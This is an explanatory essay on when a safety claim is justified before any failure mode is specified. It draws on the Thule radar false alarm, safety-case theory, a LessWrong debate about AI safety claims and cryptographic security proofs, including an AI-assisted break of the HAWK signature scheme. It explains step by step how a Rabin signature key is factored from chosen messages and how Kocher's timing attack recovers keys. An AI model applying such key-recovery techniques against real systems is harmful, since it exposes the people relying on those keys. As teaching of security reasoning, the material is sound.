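# Whether a safety claim is justified when no failure mode has yet been specified

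## What is a safety claim, and what does it mean to specify a failure mode?

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a stated use. Engineers make such claims about aircraft, reactors and railway signals, usually because a regulator or customer requires one. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make them about their models. Engineers normally list the ways a system could fail and then show that they have each one under control. Sometimes, though, people call a system safe before anyone has said how it could fail, or even what would count as failure. Safety engineers, statisticians, philosophers and lawyers have all studied when such a claim is justified, but the terms they use only partly overlap.

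The definition depends mostly on the terms "unacceptable" and "stated use". The UK Ministry of Defence's standard for contractors, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, and "harm" as an adverse impact on people, meaning death, physical or mental injury, or damage to health. Hardly any useful machine is free of all harm, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Under the Ministry's rules, the risks must be tolerable, and contractors must keep reducing them until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Only a named accountable person may judge that they have met this standard. The stated use matters because a lorry that is safe on a road may be unsafe on a frozen lake. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who drew up template safety arguments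 for autonomous systems, warn that a bare claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute until somebody breaks it down into more specific claims.

A failure criterion defines what outcome would count as the system being unsafe. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) quotes a clear one from civil aviation, where a failure condition is catastrophic if it "would prevent continued safe flight and landing". Regulators want such conditions to be so improbable that nobody expects one in the entire service life of an aircraft type, which Rushby puts at 100 million to a billion flights. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a fuel leak. A failure mode is a particular way in which the system could meet the failure criterion. For example, fuel from the leak might reach a hot part of the engine and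 set the wing on fire, so that the aircraft cannot land. Specifying a failure mode means describing it well enough that somebody could look for it, test for it or block it.

### The moon over Thule

On 30 September 1960 a US Air Force radar station at Thule, in Greenland, began operating on schedule. It was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, and its job was to watch for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The best account of what happened there is *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Defense Department in 1975, since declassified. On 5 October echoes from the moon appeared in one of the station's radar fans, and the system misidentified them as a potential missile threat. But it predicted no impact points, and the warning was treated as false by both commands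 that received it, NORAD, which ran North American air defence, and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and missiles. An investigation traced the echoes to the moon, and engineers improved the "gating", the procedures that filter unwanted signals off a radar display.

The more dramatic versions of the alarm are less well supported. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the warning reached NORAD with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the project's engineer Brainerd Holmes, describes bombers ready on their runways. Neither detail is in the declassified account, and Wright notes that some accounts describe calm officers and others describe panic. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a briefing on later false warnings, agrees with the 1975 history that people quickly understood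 the report to be false.

A pulse radar measures how far away an object is by timing the echo. An echo from a missile at the edge of Thule's range, some 3,000 miles away, would return in about three hundredths of a second. The moon is 240,000 miles away, so its echo took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out more pulses, and nothing in a late echo shows which pulse produced it. According to Time, the moon's echoes looked on the screens exactly as reflections from much nearer missiles might have looked.

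Nothing had broken, and the magazine reported that the radars "worked up to every specification". The UK Ministry of Defence defines a failure mode as an unintended behaviour that could be hazardous in the wider setting, which is broader than the snapped cable or dead chip the term tends to suggest. It also tells contractors to consider the undesired impact of a system's normal functions, and a radar's normal function is to detect whatever sends back a pulse.

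Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a mathematical proof of the warning software's correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification rests on somebody's model of the world. Every model leaves things out, since a model that left out nothing would be useless. Smith gives the example of a traffic light that changes when a detector under the road senses metal. A cyclist can wait at it indefinitely because a bicycle contains too little iron to count as traffic in the designers' model.

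Smith writes that the designers had not predicted the reflection from the moon, and Wright calls it a problem "no one had considered". Both wrote decades later and were arguing against trusting such systems with launch decisions, but the order of events supports them. Wright adds that scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks, and engineers who expected the problem would presumably have made that fix before opening the station. Nobody had written this failure mode down, although it was easy to know about because the moon rises on a published timetable.

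### What exactly is missing

"Nobody had specified the failure" can describe three quite different states of affairs, and Thule helps to keep them apart.

In one of them, nobody has said what failure would be. Smith shows how this can happen even with a missile-warning radar. The people want peace; the President takes that to mean a strong defence; the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons; and at the far end of the chain a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a particular wire. Smith asks whose intention counts if "correct" means doing what was intended. The answer affects whether the system failed on 5 October. If failure means that the radar reports an attack that is not happening, the station failed within its first week. But the warning system as a whole, including its officers, did its job if failure means that the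 United States launches weapons when nobody has attacked it. Until somebody settles which outcome matters, that evening is evidence both for and against the system's safety.

People may also agree on what counts as failure without knowing any way the system could fail. A false alarm is an obvious failure for a warning radar, even to someone who has never heard of lunar echoes. The commands that received the alarm treated it as false before an investigation identified the moon as the cause. Even when no failure mode has been specified, a failure criterion lets people notice that something has gone wrong and gives them something to search for, but it does not help them build a filter.

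The third possibility is that someone has a list of failure modes that may be incomplete. Thule's designers were probably in this position. Wainstein and colleagues describe gating as a way to filter out interference or aurora, and they say that the engineers improved it after the alarm. This suggests that the designers already knew of some sources of false echoes but had not included the moon. Adding the moon did not complete the list for the wider warning network. In November 1979, according to the National Security Archive, a simulated Soviet attack generated by software appeared on NORAD's live displays. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put twos in place of zeros in routine messages, so the Strategic Air Command received reports of first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines.

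A list can also look complete because its entries are broad. If the designers had listed "spurious echoes", the entry would in a sense have covered the moon, but nobody can design a filter against spurious echoes in general. The entry would have been useful only if it had led someone to ask what, besides missiles, returns a radar pulse over Greenland. How specific a description of a failure mode must be therefore depends on what people intend to use it for, and two engineers may disagree in good faith about whether a given failure was "on the list".

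### Being safe and being justified in saying so

Whether a system is safe depends on the system and its surroundings, but whether someone is justified in calling it safe depends on their reasons. People collect reasons because well-supported safety claims are usually true, but someone can be justified in calling a system safe and still be wrong, or be right without justification.

Rushby borrows an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees that a clock reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Rushby remarks that anyone who reviews safety arguments for a living would fault her for not considering that the clock might be wrong. Alice could also have good reasons for a false belief. Suppose that she checked the clock against the radio at noon, that it has kept good time for years, and that it stopped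 ten minutes before she looked.

A safety claim can be true without being justified, and strong evidence can support one that is false. A lift that nobody has inspected may run for forty years without hurting anyone, but the landlord who called it safe on the first day had no good reason to. Another lift may pass every inspection a competent engineer could devise and still have a flaw in its cable too small for any instrument to find. Rushby concludes that truth is available only to the omniscient, and that people who assess safety should aim for well-justified belief as their best approach to it. Theories of justification disagree about how good the reasons must be and whether facts that nobody could have known count against them.

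### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

In many industries, engineers set out their reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. This definition follows that of the UK Ministry of Defence, which also asks that the case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Rushby regards the first two as matters of taste and concentrates on the third. Engineers are supposed to revise the case throughout the system's life as the design and the record change.

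Bloomfield and colleagues describe the parts of a safety case. Claims are assertions about a property of the system or of some piece of it. Evidence is the factual material that ultimately supports the claims. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for the ministry's own project teams, says this material may be historical, analytical or experimental, and may include expert judgement. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. A broad claim at the top is divided into narrower and narrower ones until a piece of evidence can bear directly on each. A claim asserted without support is an assumption.

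If anyone had written such a case for Thule, its top claim might have been that the station will not report an attack that is not taking place. Two narrower claims would support it. The first is that the engineers have identified every source of false echoes, and the second is that the gating removes each of them. The evidence for the first would be minutes from the meetings where the engineers listed the sources, and the evidence for the second would be test recordings containing aurora and interference. The argument is logically valid, because if both narrower claims are true, no false echo gets through. But the first claim would have been false, because the engineers had not identified the moon as a source. That claim is a completeness claim, the claim inside a safety case that its authors have identified every relevant hazard or doubt.

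In philosophy, a defeater is a reason that, if believed, would remove the justification for a claim. Rushby says a defeater is to an argument as a hazard is to a system. John Pollock distinguished two kinds, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of each. In the first, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that a sheep is there, until the owner tells her that the field has no sheep in it. This is a rebutting defeater because it suggests that her belief is false. In the second, a visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets and believes that they are red, until the superintendent explains that they are lit with red lamps to make hairline cracks visible. This is an undercutting defeater because it removes the visitor's reason for thinking the widgets are red, though they may still be red.

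Safety cases face both rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A failed test or an accident rebuts the safety claim, or at least begins to. Bloomfield and colleagues list sources of doubt that include hazards the case does not treat, personal bias and tests that covered too little. These are undercutting defeaters because they weaken the support for the claim without showing that the system is dangerous. If an unlisted failure mode comes to light before it causes a failure, it tends to appear first as an undercutting defeater. On 4 October 1960, for example, someone could have asked whether anyone had checked which other objects in the sky reflect radar. The question would not have shown that a false alarm was coming, but it would have removed a reason for confidence that none was. The next day, radar reflections from the moon caused a false alarm, which rebutted the claim.

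Undercutting doubts are easy to raise, because "you may have missed something" is true of every system. If saying so were always enough to defeat a safety claim, no safety claim would ever be justified, but if it were never enough, the designers at Thule could have dismissed the question. In practice, engineers knowingly accept some defeaters that they cannot resolve, and these are called residual doubts. Much depends on whether anyone can accept "there may be failure modes that we have not thought of" in this way, since nobody can tell how large that doubt is by looking at what it contains.

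When is a person justified in calling a system safe before anyone has specified how it could fail? The answer may depend on whether the failure criterion is missing, or only the failure modes, or only the assurance that the list of failure modes is complete. It must also account for failures discovered later, which may show either that the claim was never justified or that it was justified but false. Evaluators need an answer they can use in advance, when they must decide how to look for failures they cannot name and what they may say if they find none.

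## Can a system be called safe before anyone has said what would count as unsafe?

In a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim (2023) argued that a system cannot be called safe before anyone has said what would count as unsafe. He thought people were describing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as safe without any idea of what they would call unsafe.

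The argument starts from verification, the stage at which engineers check that a system meets its requirements. This check presupposes that somebody has set a requirement, at least implicitly, and that the system could fail to meet it. Manheim gives the example of a metal rod, which a manufacturer might rate to hold a certain weight for a certain time within a certain range of temperatures. Engineers can test this, and a rod that goes outside the permitted limits has failed. The same rod may pass for one range of temperatures and fail for another, so the result always applies to a particular use.

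When Manheim wrote, he saw no comparable standard for language models. Their uses were varied and uncertain, people were still discovering whole classes of surprising failures, and nobody had specified what a model must do, what it must not do, or where people should not use it. At best, red-teamers (testers who try to provoke bad behaviour) checked many known failure modes. He concluded that verifying a model's safety is "meaningless" without a standard, ideally one that people agree is sufficient for a specific application, and added that a model released without such a standard is unsafe.

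Those two conclusions are inconsistent. If nobody has said what would count as unsafe, then "this model is unsafe" is as indefinite as "this model is safe". Manheim may have meant that releasing such a model is reckless, but that is a judgement about the people who release it. Much of the discussion under the post was about this gap.

### The objections and the replies

One reader imagined using a metal rod in a car in two worlds, one where the rod meets a safety standard and one where no such standard exists. Most people would say that the car is equally safe in both, but the reader still thought that using the rod without a standard would be "quite dumb". Manheim conceded the point and said that he had meant to write about people's claims and their confidence in them, but had communicated this less well than he had hoped. He retreated to the distinction between a system being safe and someone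 being justified in saying that it is.

Another objection was that people recognise many dangers without a written standard. Nobody has an explicit standard for whether a grizzly bear is safe, yet people can talk sensibly about when one is. Manheim answered that anyone who knows that a thing will reliably hurt people already clearly understands how it would be unsafe, and has a way to check. Pressed with the example of a system that kills 99 percent of life on Earth over ten years, which nearly everyone would call unsafe, he accepted that this was "informal but concrete" and good enough. These replies are reasonable, but they considerably weaken the post's requirement, from an agreed standard sufficient for a specific application to any outcome that people would recognise as terrible.

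The objection about evidence concerned the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testers had tried and failed to get OpenAI's GPT-4 to do dangerous things. A reader argued that the easier it is to turn GPT-4 into something dangerous, the more likely ARC would have been to succeed, so its failure is some evidence that doing so is hard. How much evidence depends on how good the search was. Manheim replied that if people can recognise some kinds of danger, they have an idea of what would be unsafe. He told another reader that such testing was a great idea, and that its existence implies that a model could do badly. That reader quoted back the sentence in which he had called "exploration or verification" meaningless. The reader was right about the sentence. Testers who try to provoke something dangerous must have some notion of what would count as success, and that notion gives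 the result a meaning, whether or not anybody has turned it into a standard.

The same reader who brought up ARC pointed out that "it would fail under this specific load" is a clear idea of being unsafe, whereas for AI people have only vague ideas of undesirable things, with a wide range of possible triggers and outcomes. Manheim first agreed, and said that people cannot claim the models are safe until they have a clear idea of what unsafe means. Later he said that a vague description allows for a vague idea of safety, and that even this would be better than what people usually mean, which is "I haven't been convinced that it's going to fail and hurt anyone." His later answer is better, because "this system will not cause mass death" is much less precise than a load rating but still rules something out, so it could turn out to be wrong.

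### What is left of the argument

During the discussion, Manheim suggested a narrower title, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in a specific way unless someone could reasonably claim it is unsafe in that way. He wrote that if somebody calls something "qwrgz", he can neither agree nor disagree, and can only ask what they mean.

Read literally, even the narrower version is too strong. Nobody could reasonably claim that a pencil is likely to explode, yet "this pencil will not explode" is true and well supported. Manheim only needs people to be able to say what an exploding pencil would be, and they can. The remaining requirement is a failure criterion, which need not be written down or exact. It also need not include a failure mode, since "kills 99 percent of life on Earth" describes an outcome but not how it would happen.

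Much of what people say about AI safety still doesn't specify what would count as unsafe. One of Manheim's critics agreed that some uses of "safe" are nearly meaningless, and gave the example of a remark they attributed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 is the safest model yet. Anyone making that comparison needs to specify in what respect one model is safer than another. The problem gets worse as systems become more general. A reader suggested that the informal standard for a building is that it doesn't collapse, whereas the standard for a system that can talk about anything covers "all types of harm". Manheim objected that builders also have to consider radon, air quality and fire exits. But builders have had a long time to develop a separate requirement and test for each concern. If a developer tests a model for help with making weapons and then announces that it is safe,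 the public has to guess whether the claim extends to medical advice.

Manheim also objected to people who conclude "it is safe" from "there's no reason to think it's unsafe". Either the developer or the critic could say what would count as unsafe, and which of them should do so first is a separate dispute.

### A criterion without a list of attacks

Cryptographers had much the same complaint about their own field 35 years earlier. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) observed in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* that people had been calling signature schemes "secure" without specifying the kind of attack. They wrote that it was no surprise if somebody later broke such a scheme with an unforeseen attack.

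A digital signature lets anyone check that a message comes from a particular person. The signer uses a secret key to produce signatures and publishes a public key that anyone can use to verify them. Goldwasser and colleagues separated what an attacker is allowed to do from what counts as success. The weakest attacker sees only the public key, while the strongest can get the signer to sign any messages he likes. The researchers thought the strongest attack was realistic because a notary has to sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. Success ranges from computing the secret key, the worst outcome for the signer, to forging a signature on one message, which may be nonsense that the attacker did not choose.

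The strongest definition combines the most generous attack with the mildest success. Cryptographers usually describe it as a game:

1. Someone generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker requests signatures on messages of his choice, and may study each answer before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker produces a message and a signature. He wins if the signature passes verification and he never requested one for that message.

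A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with limited computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. Goldwasser and colleagues defined both limits in terms of a number k, called the security parameter. The user sets k when creating the keys, and it governs quantities such as signature length. The attacker's running time may grow no faster than some polynomial in k, such as k³, and his chance of winning is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(k) once k is large enough.

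This definition doesn't specify the attacker's method. He might use algebra, luck or a technique not yet invented. Anyone can still check whether he has won by running the verification procedure and comparing his message with the list of requests. The game therefore has a perfect test oracle, the software-testing term for whatever decides whether a test was passed or failed.

The details of the criterion matter a great deal. An earlier scheme by Michael Rabin is secure under one definition and badly insecure under another. The signer publishes a number n, the product of two large secret primes, and signs a message by finding its square root modulo n (a number whose square leaves the message as the remainder after division by n). If the attacker can only see signatures on messages he did not choose, forging one for a particular message is as hard as factoring n. If he can choose the messages,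 he can use the signatures to factor n. Suppose n is 77, a tiny example, and the attacker picks 10. Its square is 100, which leaves 23 when divided by 77, so he asks the signer to sign 23. The number 23 has four square roots modulo 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the signer does not know which one the attacker started from. If the signer returns 45, the attacker adds 10 to get 55, which shares the factor 11 with 77, and this gives him the secret primes 7 and 11. The attack works about half the time, and he can repeat it if it fails.

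Goldwasser and colleagues then constructed a scheme and proved that it meets the strong definition, provided that factoring large numbers is hard. They showed how to convert any general technique for forging signatures into a technique for factoring. The conversion treats the forger as a "black box", so it works without anyone knowing how the forger produces signatures. Even an attack invented in 2050 would have to yield a way to factor large numbers. This safety claim has an exact criterion and a strong argument, with no list of failure modes. However, it depends on factoring being hard, and it covers only attackers who act within the rules the definition sets.

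### HAWK

In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. According to *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024), every scheme had to be unforgeable in the strong sense above, and NIST encouraged but did not require proofs.

One of the entries was HAWK, which is built on lattices, regular grids of points in a space of very many dimensions. Its designers hide a highly structured lattice with a secret transformation, so to find the key an attacker has to work out how the disguised lattice matches the original. Ducas, Postlethwaite and colleagues (2022) showed in *HAWK* that anyone who can forge a signature can also solve a problem they called the one more short vector problem. Their proof uses the random oracle model, which idealises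 one component of the scheme as a source of perfectly random answers. The problem was new, whereas mathematicians have studied factoring for centuries. Alagic and colleagues noted that HAWK's security arguments used elements less well studied than those of Falcon, a related scheme that NIST had already selected. They kept HAWK in the competition because it performed so well.

In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that broke the original version of the problem behind the new assumption, and the HAWK team amended the definition to account for it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, then proved that an attacker who knew a further symmetry of the right kind could reduce the search for the key to a problem of at most half the size. That would halve HAWK's security in bits, where each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Pulles was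 a member of the HAWK team. He and van Gent did not provide such a symmetry, and they wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (May 2026) listed HAWK among the nine remaining schemes. A cryptographer replying to it quoted NIST's accompanying report, which described the assumptions behind HAWK and one other candidate as "relatively novel".

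The missing symmetry turned up within weeks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on managing the project. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The expected number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for attackers, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on a single server. For the two versions meant for actual use, they estimate that the number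 of elementary operations needed falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸².

Nobody could run either of those larger attacks. The security game permits the attack, which uses only the public key, the least an attacker can have, and produces a working substitute for the secret key. But the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so HAWK remains unbroken by the 1988 definition, which counts only attacks that run in polynomial time. The attack refuted the more specific claim that a key of a given size provides a given strength. The team withdrew HAWK the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), the team confirmed the result and said that the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make the scheme uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

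The proof about forgery was not at fault. Slides by Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, titled *HAWK*, had said that formal reductions supported the design, while cryptanalysis, meaning people's attempts to break it, supported the choice of parameters. A reduction shows that one task is at least as hard as another, but not how hard either is. To judge that, HAWK's designers relied on the best attacks anyone had found, which reflect human effort as much as the properties of lattices. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that "came very close", and van Gent thinks that his own work with Pulles was one modest step short. A person reached similar results later the same week.

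Although the definition did not require anyone to name a failure mode, specialists had more or less named this one 14 months in advance. They had described what an attacker would need, but they did not know whether one could get it.

A proof can also be wrong. The specification of the HAWK signature scheme claimed properties beyond unforgeability, including that no signature should fit two different messages, even if an attacker designed the public key. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, constructed public keys under which an all-zero signature passes verification for practically any message. Dao traced the error to the published proofs, which omitted one case and in three steps relied on the unstated assumption that an attacker's key has the same properties as an honest user's.

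### Timing attacks

An attacker can also succeed by a method that the security game doesn't model. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher (1996) showed how to recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer takes to use them.

Many systems raise a known number y to a secret power x and keep the remainder after division by n. A simple program does this by working through the binary digits of x. At each digit it squares its running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by y. The time this multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. Suppose an attacker already knows the first few digits. For every y he has observed, he can repeat the program's calculation up to that point and work out how long the next multiplication would take if the next digit were 1. He then subtracts those times from the totals he measured.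 If his guess is right, this removes a real source of variation, and the remaining times differ less from one another. They differ more after a wrong guess, because the numbers he subtracted were irrelevant. He keeps the better guess and moves on to the next digit. He soon notices a mistake, because after a wrong digit none of his later guesses matches the timings.

Kocher tried this on a 120-megahertz Pentium PC, using a common software toolkit that handles the digits in pairs. With batches of 250 measurements, the correct guess left less variation than an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88 percent. He also described how the method might extract keys from the US government's Digital Signature Standard, though he called that attack theoretical at the time.

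A timing attack on a signature scheme would not refute a proof that the scheme is unforgeable. In the game used in the proof, the attacker receives only signatures, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who also measures how long each signature took. Goldwasser and colleagues carefully limited their claim to the most powerful attack open to an enemy who uses the scheme "in a natural manner". That restriction is easy to miss, and it excludes Kocher's timing attack.

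Cryptographers can respond by enlarging the game so that the attacker also sees running times, or by changing the program. Making every operation take the same time is hard, according to Kocher, because compilers and memory caches introduce variations that the programmer did not write. Adding random delays only forces the attacker to collect more measurements. Kocher preferred to multiply each input by a secret random number before the calculation and correct the result afterwards, so that the attacker no longer knows what the program is working on. He noted that even this does not provably prevent timing attacks, and that devices can also leak information through power consumption and electromagnetic radiation.

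With a definition of this kind, users don't have to list attacks, but somebody still has to list the ways in which information leaves the device, and that list may be incomplete. In its call for new signatures, NIST dealt with this problem by making unforgeability compulsory and resistance to side-channel attacks, such as Kocher's, only desirable. A scheme could therefore fully meet the compulsory requirement even if a careless implementation leaked its key to anyone who could time its operations.

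### Proof in an open environment

Smith's warning about models of the world, which the radar at Thule confirmed, applies to these proofs too, but cryptography shows that a proof can guarantee a lot when the model is small. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee does not depend on which messages people sign or how often. The theorem would still apply during a war or a stock market crash, because the signing procedure receives only strings of ones and zeros, and the proof covers every string.

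This suggests what a proof can do for a machine on a street or in a hospital. Suppose engineers prove that a robot arm's controller never commands a speed above ten centimetres a second, whatever its sensors report. The proof covers situations nobody has imagined, such as a painted-over sensor or a visitor in an unusual costume, because these can affect the controller only through its sensor readings. It does not cover a motor that fails to follow commands, or a slow arm that pins somebody against a wall. The proof holds in every environment because it makes a claim only about the commands, not about their effects.

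"This arm will not injure anyone" is a different kind of claim. To prove it, the engineers would need a model containing people, walls and everything else that could matter, along with a mathematical definition of injury. The reader who compared the two rods saw this difficulty in Manheim's demand for a standard. A standard helps only if it is reasonable, and anyone who tries to define "reasonable" must either fall back on common sense at some point or "formalise literally everything". Language models make the problem harder, because no pass-or-fail check like signature verification can decide whether a paragraph of advice will harm its reader.

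Engineers can still prove narrower properties of a system when no failure mode has been specified, for instance that a program can send data only through a monitored channel. To conclude that the system is safe, they also need reasons to believe that the hardware behaves as modelled in the proof, that whoever monitors the channel would recognise trouble, and that the system cannot cause harm in any other way. The proof does not support the last of these, which is a claim of completeness.

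## How do safety cases treat hazards that nobody has listed?

In most safety cases, engineers list the hazards, show that they have eliminated each one or made its risk acceptably small, and conclude that the system is safe. That conclusion doesn't follow from these steps alone, because the list may be incomplete. Suppose an infusion pump has three listed hazards (overdose, air in the line and electric shock) and the engineers have controlled all three perfectly. The pump can still harm a patient if its battery catches fire, a hazard nobody listed.

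The argument needs a completeness claim, which here says that the pump can harm a patient only through the three listed hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat the repaired argument as a logical implication. Let C be the claim that the system is safe, let S₁ to Sₙ be the claims that the engineers have controlled each hazard, and let W be the completeness claim. Then:

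(W and S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) implies C

Without W, C can be false even if every S is true. Bloomfield and Rushby also want W to cover combinations of hazards, which makes it a much stronger claim than it looks. Ten hazards can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a safeguard that works against one hazard may fail when another is present.

Some lists are obviously complete. Rushby gives the example of a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds and has three subsystems that take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. If the mechanism connecting them adds no significant delay, the system meets its limit. The designers know that there are only three subsystems because they put them there, but they have no equivalent way to know that they have listed every hazard.

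*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives a smaller example. An electrician has installed a light and wants to show that it is OK. The argument claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK, and that these are the only cases to consider. A doubter objects that something is missing. The concern turns out to be that any of the three parts might soon fail, even though all of them work now, and not that there is a fourth part. The paper suggests that the trouble lies in the word "OK", which the electrician had implicitly taken to mean "OK now". The list looked incomplete because nobody had settled what counted as failure, and I suspect that many disputes about missing hazards have the same cause.

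### Where Assurance 2.0 puts the doubt

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, and similar cases for properties such as security. It responds to the common practice of accepting a broad claim when narrower claims only "strongly suggest" it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a step is either fallacious or missing a premise, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. They want every step to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Whatever is needed to close the gap goes into a side-claim, which needs its own support and which reviewers can challenge. When a step argues from a list of hazards, the side-claim is the completeness claim, which says that the list leaves none out.

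Nobody can support that claim at the start of a project. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) therefore suggests a temporary side-claim that reads "something missing here". Engineers assert it without evidence to make the step deductive, and it stays in the diagram as a reminder. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) has a related device for "other doubts", such as the possibility that an assumption is wrong. Assessors identify these doubts as defeaters, evaluate them, and add an amount d to their doubt about the claim. Despite the broad label, d reflects only the doubts that somebody has identified.

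Engineers must deal with every defeater by the end of a project. They can refute it, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt. To accept one, they must show that the likelihood of having misjudged it, combined with its worst possible consequences, falls below a threshold for concern. Small doubts can also add up. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an automated software checker leaves some questions for people to decide, and ten of these might be acceptable but a hundred would not be.

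I don't see how engineers could, under these rules, accept "there may be hazards we have not thought of" as one of the small residual doubts they have agreed to live with. For an airliner, the worst consequence of an unnamed hazard is the loss of the aircraft, and nobody knows how likely such a hazard is. The engineers therefore have to address this doubt at the side-claim, with positive evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

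### The answer to "unknown unknowns"

The standard for the finished case is indefeasibility, meaning that no credible new information would change its conclusion. Rushby takes the idea from philosophers' work on knowledge. A well-known complication is that a relevant doubt can turn out to be unfounded. In one example, someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. This would undermine the belief that Tom stole the book, but she has dementia and there is no twin. Rushby thinks that a good safety case addresses such doubts in advance, so that reviewers who raise them can find the answers in it.

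He defines a case as indefeasible when there is no new information that would make people retract their belief in it "(or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any)". Nobody can check whether such information exists, so the parenthesis makes the criterion depend on what the people checking can imagine. An unimaginative team would therefore meet it more easily than an imaginative one. The designers of the Thule radar could have met it in September 1960, since none of them had thought of the moon. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 wording is too strict instead. It says that a case loses indefeasibility when "there may be doubts that we do not know about", which, read literally, disqualifies every safety case.

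Rushby anticipates the objection that nobody can think of all the "unknown unknowns". He replies that engineers can make this a doubt about the evidence rather than the logic. They adopt the general principle that a system is safe if they have eliminated or adequately mitigated all its hazards. They then carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards, and offer it as evidence that their list is complete. Reviewers can then ask whether the analysts used a good method, whether they applied it diligently, and how well it has worked in the past, instead of whether the reasoning has a gap.

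Rushby gives the same answer to a puzzle about scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless it is encased in an unyielding material, or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no end. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought this posed a real problem for how people understand and test scientific theories. Rushby advises stating the conditions one relies on, giving evidence that they are sufficient, and saying "this is where we make our stand". He grants that some philosophers might call this hubris, but prefers it to an argument that leaves its conditions open.

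Rushby insists that the move "is not a trick", and I agree, but it relocates the problem without solving it. How much it helps depends on how good the evidence for completeness can be, and Assurance 2.0 has a way to examine that. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they use, which dates from wartime codebreaking, is the logarithm of that ratio:

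log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

C is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true.

Suppose the claim is that a list of hazards is complete, and the evidence is that a second team looked for more and found none. The second team was certain to find none if the list is complete, but it would also find none if it missed every hazard that the first team missed. If an incomplete list has a one in two chance of producing this result, the result doubles the odds that the list is complete. If the chance is nine in ten, the odds rise by only a ninth. The chance might well be that high for a second team with the same training and habits of thought, however hard it worked.

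The evidence is worth little until somebody knows how often the method misses hazards, and applying the method diligently doesn't reveal that. Finding out requires comparing old hazard lists with what happened afterwards, and even that comparison counts only the missed hazards that have since appeared.

Commercial aviation probably has the best record of this sort. Rushby reports that no civil aircraft has suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the strictest level of the industry's guidelines. He says this holds despite the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, which involved a flight-control program called MCAS. As far as anyone knows, the program met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. Boeing should have caught the error by following a separate set of guidelines, which it apparently failed to apply with any diligence.

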